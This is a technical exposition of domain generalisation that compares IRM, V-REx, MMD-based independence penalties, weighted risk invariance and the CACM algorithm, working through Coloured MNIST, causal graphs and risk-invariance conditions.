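# Risk-invariant predictors and the limits of independence-based regularisation in domain generalisation

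## Domains, spurious attributes and independence penalties

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a predictive model on data from several sources so that it also works on a source it has never seen. Each source is a domain (many papers write "environment"), such as one hospital or one camera, with its own distribution of inputs and labels. The problem is harder than domain adaptation because the developer has no data from the test domain, whereas in domain adaptation they already have unlabelled examples from it. The developer therefore has to rely on the training domains and on assumptions about how domains differ.

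*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the usual failure with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can fit its training set by classifying the landscape, and it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% of the pictures from the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, which suggests that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Shuffling the two sets together, which is standard practice, discards this evidence.

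Ordinary training makes no use of it either. Write $\ell(f(X),Y)$ for the loss that a predictor $f$ incurs on an input $X$ with label $Y$. The risk of $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the default method in machine learning, pools the training data and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss. This is sound when future examples come from the same distribution as the training data. Otherwise, the predictor can owe its low loss to correlations that weaken or reverse in the next domain.

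### Coloured MNIST

The standard toy example comes from the same 2019 paper. MNIST is a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem in which colour misleads:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
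3. Choose a colour that agrees with the final label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Agreement means red for label 1 and green for label 0.

Each training domain holds 30,000 images and the test domain 10,000, according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020). As *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) points out, the finished image contains exactly the information in the pair (digit figure, colour), so the behaviour of an ideal predictor can be calculated directly. The table gives error rates, with the cross-entropy loss in brackets (the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label). These values are calculated with the two labels equally common and each predictor's probabilities fitted to the pooled training data.

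| Predictor | Training domain, colour agrees 90% | Training domain, colour agrees 80% | Test domain, colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 10% (0.34) | 20% (0.51) | 90% (1.72) |
| Shape only, reading every digit correctly | 25% (0.56) | 25% (0.56) | 25% (0.56) |
| Shape and colour, combined as well as possible | 10% (0.29) | 20% (0.42) | 90% (1.38) |

The bottom row shows the result of ERM with unlimited data from the two training domains and a perfect optimiser. Across those domains combined, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, so the best prediction follows colour when the two disagree. Colour is as informative about the label in the test domain as in the first training domain, but the association is reversed.

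Real networks come close to these figures. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small network with ERM and measured 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. A network given only grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0% respectively, just under the 75% maximum that the label noise allows. Its training accuracy was about 14 points lower than the first network's, but its accuracy was nearly the same in all domains. A predictor is risk-invariant if its risk is the same in every domain of a family, as it is for an ideal predictor that uses only shape.

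### Causal features and spurious attributes

In this example, the digit's shape is the causal feature $X_c$, the part of the input whose relation to the label stays the same across domains. Colour is a spurious attribute $A$, which affects the image and correlates with the label but does not cause the label. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) gives medical examples of spurious attributes, including the hospital an X-ray came from and a vertical shift of the image.

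Developers never observe causal features directly. An image data set contains pixels, and no column gives the shape of the digit alone. Spurious attributes often do have a column, because hospitals record which site took a scan and photographers note where they took a picture. A spurious attribute without a column is called unobserved and is written $U$.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph draws each variable as a node, with an arrow from every cause to each of its direct effects and no loops. For Coloured MNIST the arrows are:

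- shape → label → colour
- domain → colour
- shape → image ← colour

A reader can use such a graph to work out, without looking at the data, which variables must be statistically independent and under what conditions. The rules are based on what happens at the middle node of a path.

In a chain such as shape → label → colour, the two ends depend on each other, but conditioning on the middle (looking only at cases where it has one fixed value) removes the dependence. For example, in a sample of 4,000 images from the pooled training data, half have label 1. A digit from 5 to 9 appears in 1,350 of the 2,000 red images (67.5%) but only 650 of the 2,000 green ones (32.5%), so shape and colour are related. Among the images with label 1, a high digit appears in 1,275 of the 1,700 red ones and 225 of the 300 green ones. Both shares are 75%, so colour gives no further information about shape once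 the label is fixed.

In a fork, two variables share a common cause, and conditioning on that cause removes the association it creates between them. Suppose one hospital treats mostly severe cases and stamps its X-rays with a metal marker, while another treats mild cases and uses no marker. The hospital is the common cause, so the marker predicts severe illness in the combined records but not within either hospital.

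Colliders behave the opposite way, because conditioning on one can make its independent causes dependent. A collider is a node with two arrows pointing into it, like colour in domain → colour ← label. Half the images in each training domain have label 1, so domain and label are independent. Among the red images, however, label 1 makes up 90% in one domain and 80% in the other, so domain and label are dependent given colour. Colour is an unstable predictor in precisely this sense, since the same colour implies different odds of label 1 in different domains.

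D-separation combines these cases into a general rule. A set of variables $Z$ blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in $Z$, or a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in $Z$. If $Z$ blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given $Z$ in any distribution that the graph can generate. In Coloured MNIST, two paths connect shape and colour, one through the label and one through the image. Conditioning on the label blocks the first, and the second is already blocked because the image is a collider. No path runs through the domain, because it has only one arrow. Shape and colour are therefore independent within each class, but not overall.

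### Where the penalties came from

The idea of using several domains to find causes comes from statistics. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015; journal version 2016) started from the observation that the distribution of a target given all its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on any variable except the target. Their method tests sets of candidate predictors, keeps every set whose relation to the target looks the same in all environments, and reports the variables that all the kept sets share. It needs measured variables that could plausibly be causes, such as the activity of individual genes, rather than single pixels.

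Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, trained a network in which a label predictor and a domain classifier share one representation. The domain classifier predicts which domain the input came from. On the backward pass, a layer reverses the sign of the domain classifier's gradient, so the representation changes to make the domains harder to tell apart. They designed the method for domain adaptation, with unlabelled data from the target domain, and others later applied it to domain generalisation. It does not prevent a network from relying on colour in Coloured MNIST. Half the images are red in every domain, so a representation that holds only colour gives no information about the domain, but a label predictor that uses it still errs 90% of the time in the test domain.

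Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues built the example, instead requires that the same classifier on top of the representation be optimal in every training domain. Shape meets this requirement, but colour does not, because a red image has a 90% chance of label 1 in one domain and 80% in the other. In their 2019 experiment, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the test domain, against 17.1% for ERM.

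The method did not work well in general. Two years later, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* showed that its practical version can miss the natural invariance even on very simple problems, and can then generalise worse than ERM. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, also cite a result that, in a simple linear model of the data, IRM needs more training domains than the spurious features have dimensions, which for images could mean a great many hospitals.

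IRM has to infer what is spurious from differences between domains. When the spurious attribute is recorded, a method can use it more directly. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) used such records during training to make the representation independent of the attribute, and Kaur and colleagues extended the approach to several attributes at once. Both groups use a causal graph to determine which independences the causal features satisfy, then require the learned representation to satisfy them too.

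### The training objective and the maximum mean discrepancy

Split the predictor into a representation $\phi$, which summarises the input, and a classifier $h$, which turns the summary into a prediction. Independence-based regularisation then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\cdot\mathrm{Penalty}(\phi)$$

The first term is the ERM loss over $n$ training examples. The penalty measures how far $\phi$ is from satisfying the chosen independence constraint, and the weight $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how much the violation counts; at $\lambda=0$ the method is ERM. With several attributes, Kaur and colleagues give each its own penalty and weight.

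The penalty needs a measure of dependence that can be estimated from samples and reduced by gradient descent. If the attribute takes two values, $\phi$ is independent of it exactly when $\phi$ has the same distribution among examples with each value. The penalty can therefore measure the distance between these two distributions. Both research groups use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The MMD is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any function in a class $\mathcal{F}$.

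$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[g(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[g(z)]\Big)$$

$\mathcal{F}$ needs to be large enough to distinguish different distributions but small enough for a finite sample to give a usable estimate. Gretton and colleagues note that functions built from a polynomial of degree two, for example, cannot separate distributions that share a mean and a variance. They use a class of smooth functions generated by a kernel, a formula $k(z,z')$ for how similar two points are. With the common Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The kernel also makes it unnecessary to search through $\mathcal{F}$, because the squared MMD is the mean similarity of pairs within the first sample, plus the mean similarity within the second, minus twice the mean similarity across the two.

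To enforce independence within each class, the developer computes the MMD separately for each label and sums or averages the results. Makar and colleagues warn that a network can overfit this penalty as it can overfit the loss, so a small value on the training data does not prove independence. They therefore recompute the MMD on held-out data and discard any model for which it differs significantly from zero.

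Coloured MNIST is simple enough to work out the trade-off by hand. Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain all functions with values between 0 and 1, and average the MMD over the two labels. A representation that keeps shape and colour has an average training loss of 0.35 and a penalty of 1, because colour can be read directly from it. One that keeps only shape has a loss of 0.56 and a penalty of 0. A constant representation also has a penalty of 0, but its loss is 0.69. Of these three, the shape-only representation minimises the objective whenever $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.21.

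The result depends on choosing the right constraint. If the developer instead penalises unconditional dependence on colour, the shape predictor incurs a penalty of 0.35 (the gap between 67.5% and 32.5%) and has the lowest objective only for $\lambda$ between roughly 0.32 and 0.37. Above that range, the constant predictor has the lowest objective.

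## What equal risk across domains requires

Risk can only be invariant relative to a stated family of distributions. Makar and colleagues define theirs by letting one thing change between domains: how often each value of the spurious attribute accompanies each label. In their setting the label and the attribute are both binary, and they correlate without either causing the other. The label produces the causal features, as pneumonia produces a shadow on the lung, and the causal features and the attribute together produce the image. If $P_s$ is the source distribution behind the training data, the family contains every distribution of the form

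$$P_t(X,X_c,A,Y)=P_s(X\mid X_c,A)\;P_s(X_c\mid Y)\;P_s(Y)\;P_t(A\mid Y)$$

Only the last factor varies, and it can vary freely. The label frequencies $P(Y)$ stay the same, and so does $P(X\mid A,Y)$, the distribution of images for each combination of attribute and label. A risk-invariant predictor has the same risk on every member of the family, and is optimal if no other risk-invariant predictor has a lower risk. The three domains of Coloured MNIST belong to one such family.

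### Splitting the risk by group

Divide the examples into groups by attribute and label, and let $r(a,y)$ be the predictor's mean loss in the group with attribute $a$ and label $y$. The overall risk is the average of these group losses, weighted by group size. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, write it as

$$R_t(f)=\sum_{y}P(y)\sum_{a}P_t(a\mid y)\;r(a,y)$$

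The group losses need no subscript $t$ because images within a group have the same distribution in every domain. Domains differ only in the weights $P_t(a\mid y)$.

With a binary attribute, raising $P_t(A=1\mid y)$ by $\delta$ changes the risk by $\delta\,P(y)\,[r(1,y)-r(0,y)]$. If the bracketed difference is zero for both labels, changing these probabilities cannot alter the risk. If it is nonzero for either label, changing the probability for that label alone does alter it. The risk is therefore invariant exactly when, for each label, $r(a,y)$ does not vary with $a$, though it may still differ between labels. For a predictor that fails this condition, the highest and lowest risks in the family differ by $\sum_y P(y)\,|r(1,y)-r(0,y)|$.

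In Coloured MNIST, a predictor that uses only colour is always right when colour matches the label and always wrong when it does not, so its error rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the domain. An ideal shape predictor misclassifies 25% of the images in each of the four groups.

The condition would be weaker if the family were smaller. Suppose green digits are faint, so a model misreads 40% of green images and 10% of red ones, whatever the label. The group losses depend on colour, but the model's error is 25% in all three Coloured MNIST domains because half the images in each are red. Its error would be 16% in a domain where 80% of both classes are red, and 34% in one where 80% are green. Equal risk on a few test domains is therefore weak evidence of equal risk across the whole family.

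The fixed label frequencies matter too. A model that misses 10% of sick patients and raises a false alarm for 30% of healthy ones has a 20% error rate when half the patients are sick and 28% when a tenth are, even if it doesn't depend on a spurious attribute. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which deals with models trained on data from several sources, gives the general result that if predictions are independent of the source within each class, the risk depends only on the model's performance on each class and how common the classes are. Makar and D'Amour note that one could extend the definition to changing label frequencies by comparing reweighted risks.

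### Separation is sufficient but not necessary

Separation requires predictions to be independent of the attribute within each class, $f(X)\perp A\mid Y$. For a fixed label, the loss depends only on the prediction, so under separation the loss is also independent of the attribute within each class. Therefore $r(0,y)=r(1,y)$ for both labels, and the predictor is risk-invariant.

The converse fails, because equal average losses do not imply equal distributions of predictions. Suppose a model gives every man with pneumonia a probability of 0.8, but gives half the women with pneumonia 0.9 and the other half 0.711. The mean cross-entropy loss is 0.223 for both sexes. If the mean losses on healthy patients match as well, the model is risk-invariant without satisfying separation. A clinic that treated everyone with a probability above 0.75 would treat all the sick men but only half the sick women.

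When yes-or-no predictions are scored by error rate, equal loss across groups within each class is equivalent to separation. A group's loss is then its share of wrong answers, and separation requires these shares to be equal within each class.

### The unconfounded distribution

Risk invariance alone is easy to achieve. A predictor that gives every image a probability of 0.5 has the same loss in every group and so in every domain. The word "optimal" in the definition excludes this predictor in Coloured MNIST, because the shape predictor is also risk-invariant and has a lower loss.

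To find the optimal risk-invariant predictor, Makar and colleagues use the distribution in the family under which the attribute is independent of the label. They call this the unconfounded distribution, $P^\circ$, and obtain it by setting $P^\circ(A\mid Y)=P_s(A)$. In Coloured MNIST, it is the domain in which colour matches the label half the time. They state in Proposition 1 that the best predictor under $P^\circ$ uses only the causal features and is an optimal risk-invariant predictor for the whole family.

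The proof starts from the causal graph. Under $P^\circ$ the only open path from the label to the image runs through $X_c$, so once $X_c$ is known, the rest of the image adds no information about the label. The best prediction from the image, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$, therefore equals $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_c]$. Makar and colleagues assume that the image determines $X_c$ exactly, so a model can in principle compute this prediction from pixels. The predictor's risk depends only on the joint distribution of $X_c$ and $Y$, which is $P_s(X_c\mid Y)P_s(Y)$ in every member of the family, so the predictor is risk-invariant. No other risk-invariant predictor can have a lower risk, because it would also have a lower risk under $P^\circ$, where this one is already the best possible.

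The proposition reduces a problem about infinitely many distributions to ordinary risk minimisation on a single distribution. Developers rarely have data from $P^\circ$, but they can imitate that distribution by giving more weight to rare combinations of attribute and label, if every combination occurs in the training data.

Makar and colleagues also bound the error that remains when a representation is only approximately independent of the attribute. If the maximum mean discrepancy between the two attribute values is at most $\tau$ under $P^\circ$, then the risk on any member of the family exceeds the risk under $P^\circ$ by less than $2\tau$. The proof requires the representation to determine the label exactly, which is impossible in Coloured MNIST because its labels are randomly flipped.

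The assumption that the image reveals $X_c$ can fail as well. Makar and D'Amour give the example of heart conditions, which look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults. The optimal risk-invariant predictor would then take a different form.

### How close separation and risk invariance are in practice

Makar and D'Amour call the relation between separation and risk invariance a "practical near-equivalence". Separation implies risk invariance, and the optimal risk-invariant predictor satisfies separation because it is a function of $X_c$, which is independent of the attribute within each class. They do not claim that every risk-invariant predictor satisfies separation, and the pneumonia example above shows that some do not.

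Separation is also a standard fairness criterion, often called equalised odds. The common assumption that a fairer model must be less accurate generally holds on the training distribution, where a model that satisfies separation has a higher risk than the best unconstrained model because it does not use a useful correlation. But its risk cannot rise when that correlation changes, and no risk-invariant model has a lower risk than the best model that satisfies separation.

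They tested this on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, with patient sex as the attribute. They kept 21,232 studies that showed either definite pneumonia or no abnormality, and sampled the training data so that 30% of cases had pneumonia, 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. This meant that about 79% of the women and under 5% of the men in the training data had pneumonia. Across six test sets, the 90% figure ranged from 10% to 95%.

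An ordinary network performed best on data like its training set, and its performance fell steeply as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened and reversed. Models that violated equalised odds less also tended to have a smaller gap between their highest and lowest test risk. Violations of demographic parity, which requires the same average prediction for both sexes regardless of label, showed no such pattern. Pneumonia was more common among the women in the training data, so a model can equalise the averages only by distorting its predictions. The network penalised for overall dependence on sex learned to use sex in the opposite direction.

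A penalty for dependence within each class should have worked in theory, but the network still relied somewhat on sex. Makar and D'Amour attribute this to small samples, because each training batch held 64 images and splitting them by label left few from which to estimate the discrepancy. A penalty on reweighted data gave more equal risks and smaller violations of equalised odds. Across the six test sets, the proportions for both labels changed together, so errors could in principle have cancelled as they did with the faint green digits. The equalised-odds measure is a useful complement because it compares the sexes within each label.

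### Invariance without a recorded attribute

The group losses $r(a,y)$ can be computed only if $A$ was recorded. IRM and a later method, variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), require only the domain each example came from. The two methods impose different conditions on the training domains.

IRM, which requires one classifier $h$ to be optimal in every training domain, solves the following problem:

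$$\min_{\phi,\,h}\;\sum_{e}R_e(h\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\in\arg\min_{\bar h}R_e(\bar h\circ\phi)\;\text{ for every training domain } e$$

With squared error or cross-entropy, the constraint requires the average label for a given value of $\phi(X)$ to be the same in every domain where that value occurs. The constrained problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead. They multiply the model's output by a dummy factor of 1 and penalise the squared gradient of each domain's risk with respect to that factor. If the gradient is nonzero, rescaling the output would lower the risk in that domain, so the classifier is not optimal there.

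IRM aims for a low worst-case risk, $\max_e R_e(f)$, over all domains, including unseen ones, and its objective does not require the risks to be equal. Toyota and Fukumizu (2024) prove in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* that an exact solution achieves low worst-case risk under certain conditions. They use a stricter form of invariance, in which the whole distribution of the label given $\phi(X)$ must match across domains. The most demanding conditions are that every relation that is stable across the training domains is stable across all domains, and that the training domains together cover all values of the causal features. The practical penalty can fail even on simple problems (see the previous section).

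V-REx penalises differences in risk directly. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add the variance of the training risks to their sum:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(f)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big)$$

At $\beta=0$ this is ordinary training on equally sized domains, and when $\beta$ is very large, making the risks equal matters more than making them low. In Coloured MNIST, the best predictor from shape and colour combined has losses of 0.29 and 0.42 in the two training domains. The variance of these losses is only about 0.005, so the predictor from shape alone, which has a loss of 0.56 in both domains, has the lower objective only when $\beta$ exceeds roughly 89. Training can therefore raise the risk in every training domain to make the risks equal.

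Krueger and colleagues measured 68.7% test accuracy for V-REx on Coloured MNIST, against 66.9% for IRM. They tuned the settings for both methods on the test domain, which a developer could not do in practice. When they chose settings using only the training domains, on the DomainBed benchmark suite's version of the task, V-REx, IRM and ordinary training all scored about 52%.

The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) relates these ideas to fairness criteria by treating the domain as the protected attribute. It links invariant learning, the approach behind IRM, to sufficiency, which requires the label to be independent of the domain given the prediction. Separation instead requires the prediction to be independent of the domain given the label. A model can satisfy either condition without the other.

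### When the causal predictor has unequal risk

An example from the original IRM paper shows how far the two objectives can diverge. Arjovsky and colleagues generate a cause $X_1$ with variance $\sigma^2$, a target $Y$ equal to $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $X_2$ equal to $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The value of $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other.

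The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ in both domains, so it satisfies the IRM constraint, but its mean squared error is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The best coefficient for predicting from $X_2$ alone is 0.952 in the first domain and 0.976 in the second, which violates the constraint. Predicting that $Y$ equals $X_2$, however, gives a mean squared error of 1 in both domains. No other linear combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ has equal errors, so the V-REx penalty is zero for this rule, which uses the spurious variable, and positive for predicting from the cause. If an intervention sets $X_2$ to a million in a new domain, the rule predicts a million whatever the value of $Y$. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx performed poorly on tasks of this kind, where the noise in the target varies between domains.

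Unequal risk can arise even when the relation between causal features and label is identical everywhere. Suppose a predictor that uses only causal features errs on 5% of easy scans and 45% of hard ones. A hospital with equal numbers of each has an error rate of 25%. A hospital where 80% of the scans are hard has an error rate of 37%:

$$0.5\times 5\%+0.5\times 45\%=25\%\qquad\qquad 0.2\times 5\%+0.8\times 45\%=37\%$$

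A penalty on unequal risk would count against the predictor, even though it has not become worse and no spurious attribute contributes to the gap in risk. A predictor that gets 40% of scans wrong in both hospitals would incur no penalty.

The family that Makar and colleagues use excludes this situation because it fixes both $P(Y)$ and $P(X_c\mid Y)$, which keeps the mix of easy and hard cases constant. Krueger and colleagues prove that a predictor with equal risk under every possible intervention on the inputs must use the causal mechanism, but their proof excludes the situation by assuming that cases are equally difficult in all domains. Hospitals are unlikely to meet this assumption, since a specialist centre receives the patients whom other hospitals found hard to diagnose.

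### Weighted risk invariance

Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, keep the idea of comparing risks but first correct for differences in the mix of cases. They assume that $P(Y\mid X_c)$ is the same in every domain while $P(X_c)$ may change, as when the share of smokers differs between hospitals but the effect of smoking on lung cancer does not. For two domains $i$ and $j$, they weight each example from domain $i$ by how common its causal features are in domain $j$, and vice versa. Weighted risk invariance requires the two results to be equal:

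$$\mathbb{E}_{P_i}\big[p_j(X_c)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{P_j}\big[p_i(X_c)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

In the example of the two hospitals, easy scans from the first get a weight of 0.2 and hard ones 0.8, while all scans from the second get 0.5. The weighted errors are then equal:

$$0.5\times 0.2\times 5\%+0.5\times 0.8\times 45\%=18.5\%$$
$$0.2\times 0.5\times 5\%+0.8\times 0.5\times 45\%=18.5\%$$

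Any predictor that uses only causal features satisfies this condition. However, if the domains have no causal features in common, all the weights are zero and every predictor satisfies it. For linear regression, Wong and colleagues prove that a predictor that satisfies the condition must ignore the spurious features if there are more training domains than spurious dimensions and the weighted domains are not degenerate in this way.

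Their training objective is the ordinary risk plus a penalty on the squared difference between the two sides, summed over pairs of domains. But the weights depend on the causal features, which the model is supposed to find. Wong and colleagues alternate between estimating how common the current features are in each domain and retraining the predictor with those estimates, but they offer no guarantee that this converges.

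Two variants of Coloured MNIST were used to test the method. In both, the chance of a flipped label depends on the digit, so some digits are harder than others. In the second variant, the proportions of each digit also differ between domains. On a simplified version of the second variant, with only the digit and colour as inputs, the V-REx penalty was 0.0011 for a digit-only predictor and 0.0004 for a colour-only one, so it favoured colour, the spurious attribute. The weighted penalty was zero for the digit-only predictor and 0.0008 for the colour-only one. The table gives test accuracy on the full images, averaged over five runs.

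| Method | Difficulty varies by digit | Difficulty varies and digit mix differs between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1% | 74.7% |

V-REx lost about nine points when the digit mix changed, while the weighted method lost less than one. All four methods used validation data from the test domain. The advantage nearly disappeared on five real-world image data sets from DomainBed, where every method used the same pretrained features. Weighted risk invariance averaged 62.5% there, compared with 62.0% for ordinary training. The correction works where the experimenters built in the problem it addresses, but these results do not show how often that problem dominates in natural data.

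Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) also allow risks to differ in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, which studies regression and minimises the largest risk across the training domains. One version replaces risk with regret, the amount by which a predictor's risk exceeds that of the best predictor, and for this version they prove a guarantee on unseen test distributions. If the 5% and 45% error rates in the hospital example are the lowest achievable, the causal predictor has zero regret in both hospitals and is not penalised for its unequal risks.

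Using regret still requires varied training domains. In the two training domains of Coloured MNIST, predicting from colour alone gives the lowest possible error rate, so its regret is zero. The shape predictor has a regret of 15 percentage points in one domain and 5 in the other. It would rank above the colour predictor only if training included a domain in which colour is misleading.

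## Deriving independence constraints from a causal graph

The family of distributions in the previous section assumes that the label produces the causal features, as pneumonia produces a shadow on an X-ray. Kaur and colleagues instead start from graphs in which the causal features determine the label, as the shape of a digit determines what an annotator writes down. The direction of the arrow between the label and the causal features affects which independences those features satisfy, and therefore which penalty a developer should use.

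### The canonical graph and four kinds of shift

Their canonical graph has the following fixed parts:

- causal features → label
- causal features → input ← attributes
- domain → attributes

It leaves open how each attribute is related to the label. Kaur and colleagues distinguish four possibilities, which they call types of shift:

- **Independent:** the attribute has no relation to the label. Hospitals stain tissue slides in different ways whether or not a slide contains a tumour.
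- **Causal:** the label influences the attribute. The creators of Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, chose a water or land background according to the type of bird.
- **Confounded:** the attribute and the label share a cause. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of product reviews. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and readers of book reviews may be quicker to mark a review as helpful, so positive reviews look more helpful.
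- **Selected:** whether an example enters the data depends on both its label and its attribute. Veitch and colleagues imagine a data set restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films attract that many but most romantic comedies do, genre predicts the rating within the data set.

A single data set can contain several types of attribute. Kaur and colleagues built such a data set from MNIST, in which colour depends on the label (causal) and the digit's angle varies only by domain (independent).

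### The constraints for each type

For each type, d-separation gives the independences between $X_c$ and the attribute. The last column of the table applies when the domains also differ in their causal features.

| Type of shift | Same mix of causal features in every domain | Mix differs between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $X_c\perp A$ and $X_c\perp A\mid Y$ | $X_c\perp A\mid E$ and $X_c\perp A\mid Y,E$ |
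| Causal | $X_c\perp A\mid Y$ | $X_c\perp A\mid Y,E$ |
| Confounded | $X_c\perp A$ | $X_c\perp A\mid E$ |
| Selected | $X_c\perp A\mid Y$ | $X_c\perp A\mid Y,E$ |

The constraints in the last column also hold when the mix is the same everywhere, in which case $X_c\perp E$ also holds for every type except selected.

Coloured MNIST is an example of the causal type, where conditioning on the label removes the link between shape and colour. In the confounded type, conditioning on the label creates a link. If $C$ is the common cause, two paths connect the causal features to the attribute:

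- $X_c$ → input ← $A$
- $X_c$ → label ← $C$ → $A$

Each path between $X_c$ and $A$ contains a collider, which is the input on one path and the label on the other, so the two variables are independent. Conditioning on the label opens the path through $C$.

Suppose half of all reviews are well written and half are about books, with no relation between the two. Every book review is positive and every other review is negative. Readers mark a review as helpful if it is well written or about a book. Half the positive reviews and half the negative reviews are then well written, so writing quality is independent of sentiment. But among the reviews marked as helpful, all the negative ones are well written, since nothing else could have earned them that mark, while only half the positive ones are. A penalty for dependence within each class would therefore count against a representation that contained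 only writing quality.

In the selected type, the relevant path is $X_c$ → label → selection ← $A$. The data contain only selected examples, so every analysis conditions on selection, which is a collider, and this makes $X_c$ and $A$ dependent. Also conditioning on the label blocks the path again. Kaur and colleagues assume that $P(Y\mid X_c)$ is the same everywhere, but discarding examples according to their label can change it. They note that this type therefore needs an extra assumption, either that the causal features predict the label perfectly or that the noise in the label is independent of whatever drives the selection.

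### When domains differ in their causal features

One hospital may see more women or more advanced cases than another. This creates another path, $X_c$ — $E$ → $A$, where the line without an arrowhead stands for any kind of correlation. Conditioning on the domain $E$ blocks this path, but conditioning on the label does not.

For example, suppose 80% of the cancer patients at one hospital have large tumours and 90% of its scans are bright. At another hospital of the same size, the figures are 40% and 10%. Brightness has no relation to tumour size within either hospital. Among the pooled cancer patients, however, 76% of those with bright scans have large tumours, compared with 44% of those with dark scans. A penalty that conditions on the diagnosis alone would therefore discourage the model from representing tumour size.

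*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) had already made a similar point about penalties that compare domains. If the domains contain different objects (different patients, for example), the causal features depend on the domain, both overall and within each class. A method that forces its features to be independent of the domain in either sense will not recover the causal features, even with unlimited data.

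Kaur and colleagues therefore recommend conditioning on the domain whenever the developer is unsure. This raised accuracy by about five points on photographs of toys, where the domains contained different toys. One drawback is that conditioning divides the data into smaller groups. It also has no effect if the attribute has only one value in each domain, as when every digit in a domain is rotated by the same angle, because every representation satisfies the constraint when the attribute doesn't vary within a domain.

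### The CACM algorithm

Kaur and colleagues turn these rules into a training method called Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). The developer supplies a causal graph and the recorded attributes, and the method proceeds as follows:

1. For each recorded variable other than the label, check whether d-separation makes it independent of $X_c$ without conditioning on anything. If so, add that constraint to a list.
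2. If not, look for a set of other recorded variables, possibly including the label, that makes the two independent. Add the constraint conditional on that set.
3. Train the model on the ordinary loss plus an MMD penalty for each constraint on the list.

If the problem fits the canonical graph, the developer only has to name the type of each attribute and can take the constraints from the table. For an attribute of the causal type, the penalty compares every pair of attribute values within each class and domain:

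$$\sum_{e}\sum_{y}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(\phi(X)\mid a_i,y,e),\;P(\phi(X)\mid a_j,y,e)\big)$$

For an attribute of the independent type, CACM compares whole domains instead of attribute values if the domains are recorded. This is more statistically efficient because one hospital's slides may show many slightly different stain colours. But the comparison enforces $\phi\perp E$, which the causal features violate when their distribution differs between domains, so it is safe only when the developer can rule out such a difference.

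Identifying an attribute's type requires some knowledge of how the data were generated. A statistical test can show whether an attribute is independent of the label, but data alone can distinguish the other three types only in special cases, such as when the developer has recorded every attribute, all the correlated ones share one type and the causal features do not vary by domain. Kaur and colleagues argue that the type is still much easier to establish than a full causal graph. For instance, the creators of Waterbirds know that they chose the backgrounds to match the birds.

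### What existing methods enforce

Many earlier methods can be read as enforcing an independence constraint that involves the domain, and Kaur and colleagues sort them by the constraint they enforce. Here, "MMD" means the training method that uses the distance of the same name, and C-MMD is its within-class version. DANN is the domain-adversarial network of Ganin and colleagues, and CORAL matches the covariances of the representation across domains.

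| Constraint | Methods |
|---|---|
| $\phi\perp E$ | MMD, DANN, CORAL |
| $\phi\perp E\mid Y$ | C-MMD |
| $Y\perp E\mid\phi$ | IRM, V-REx |

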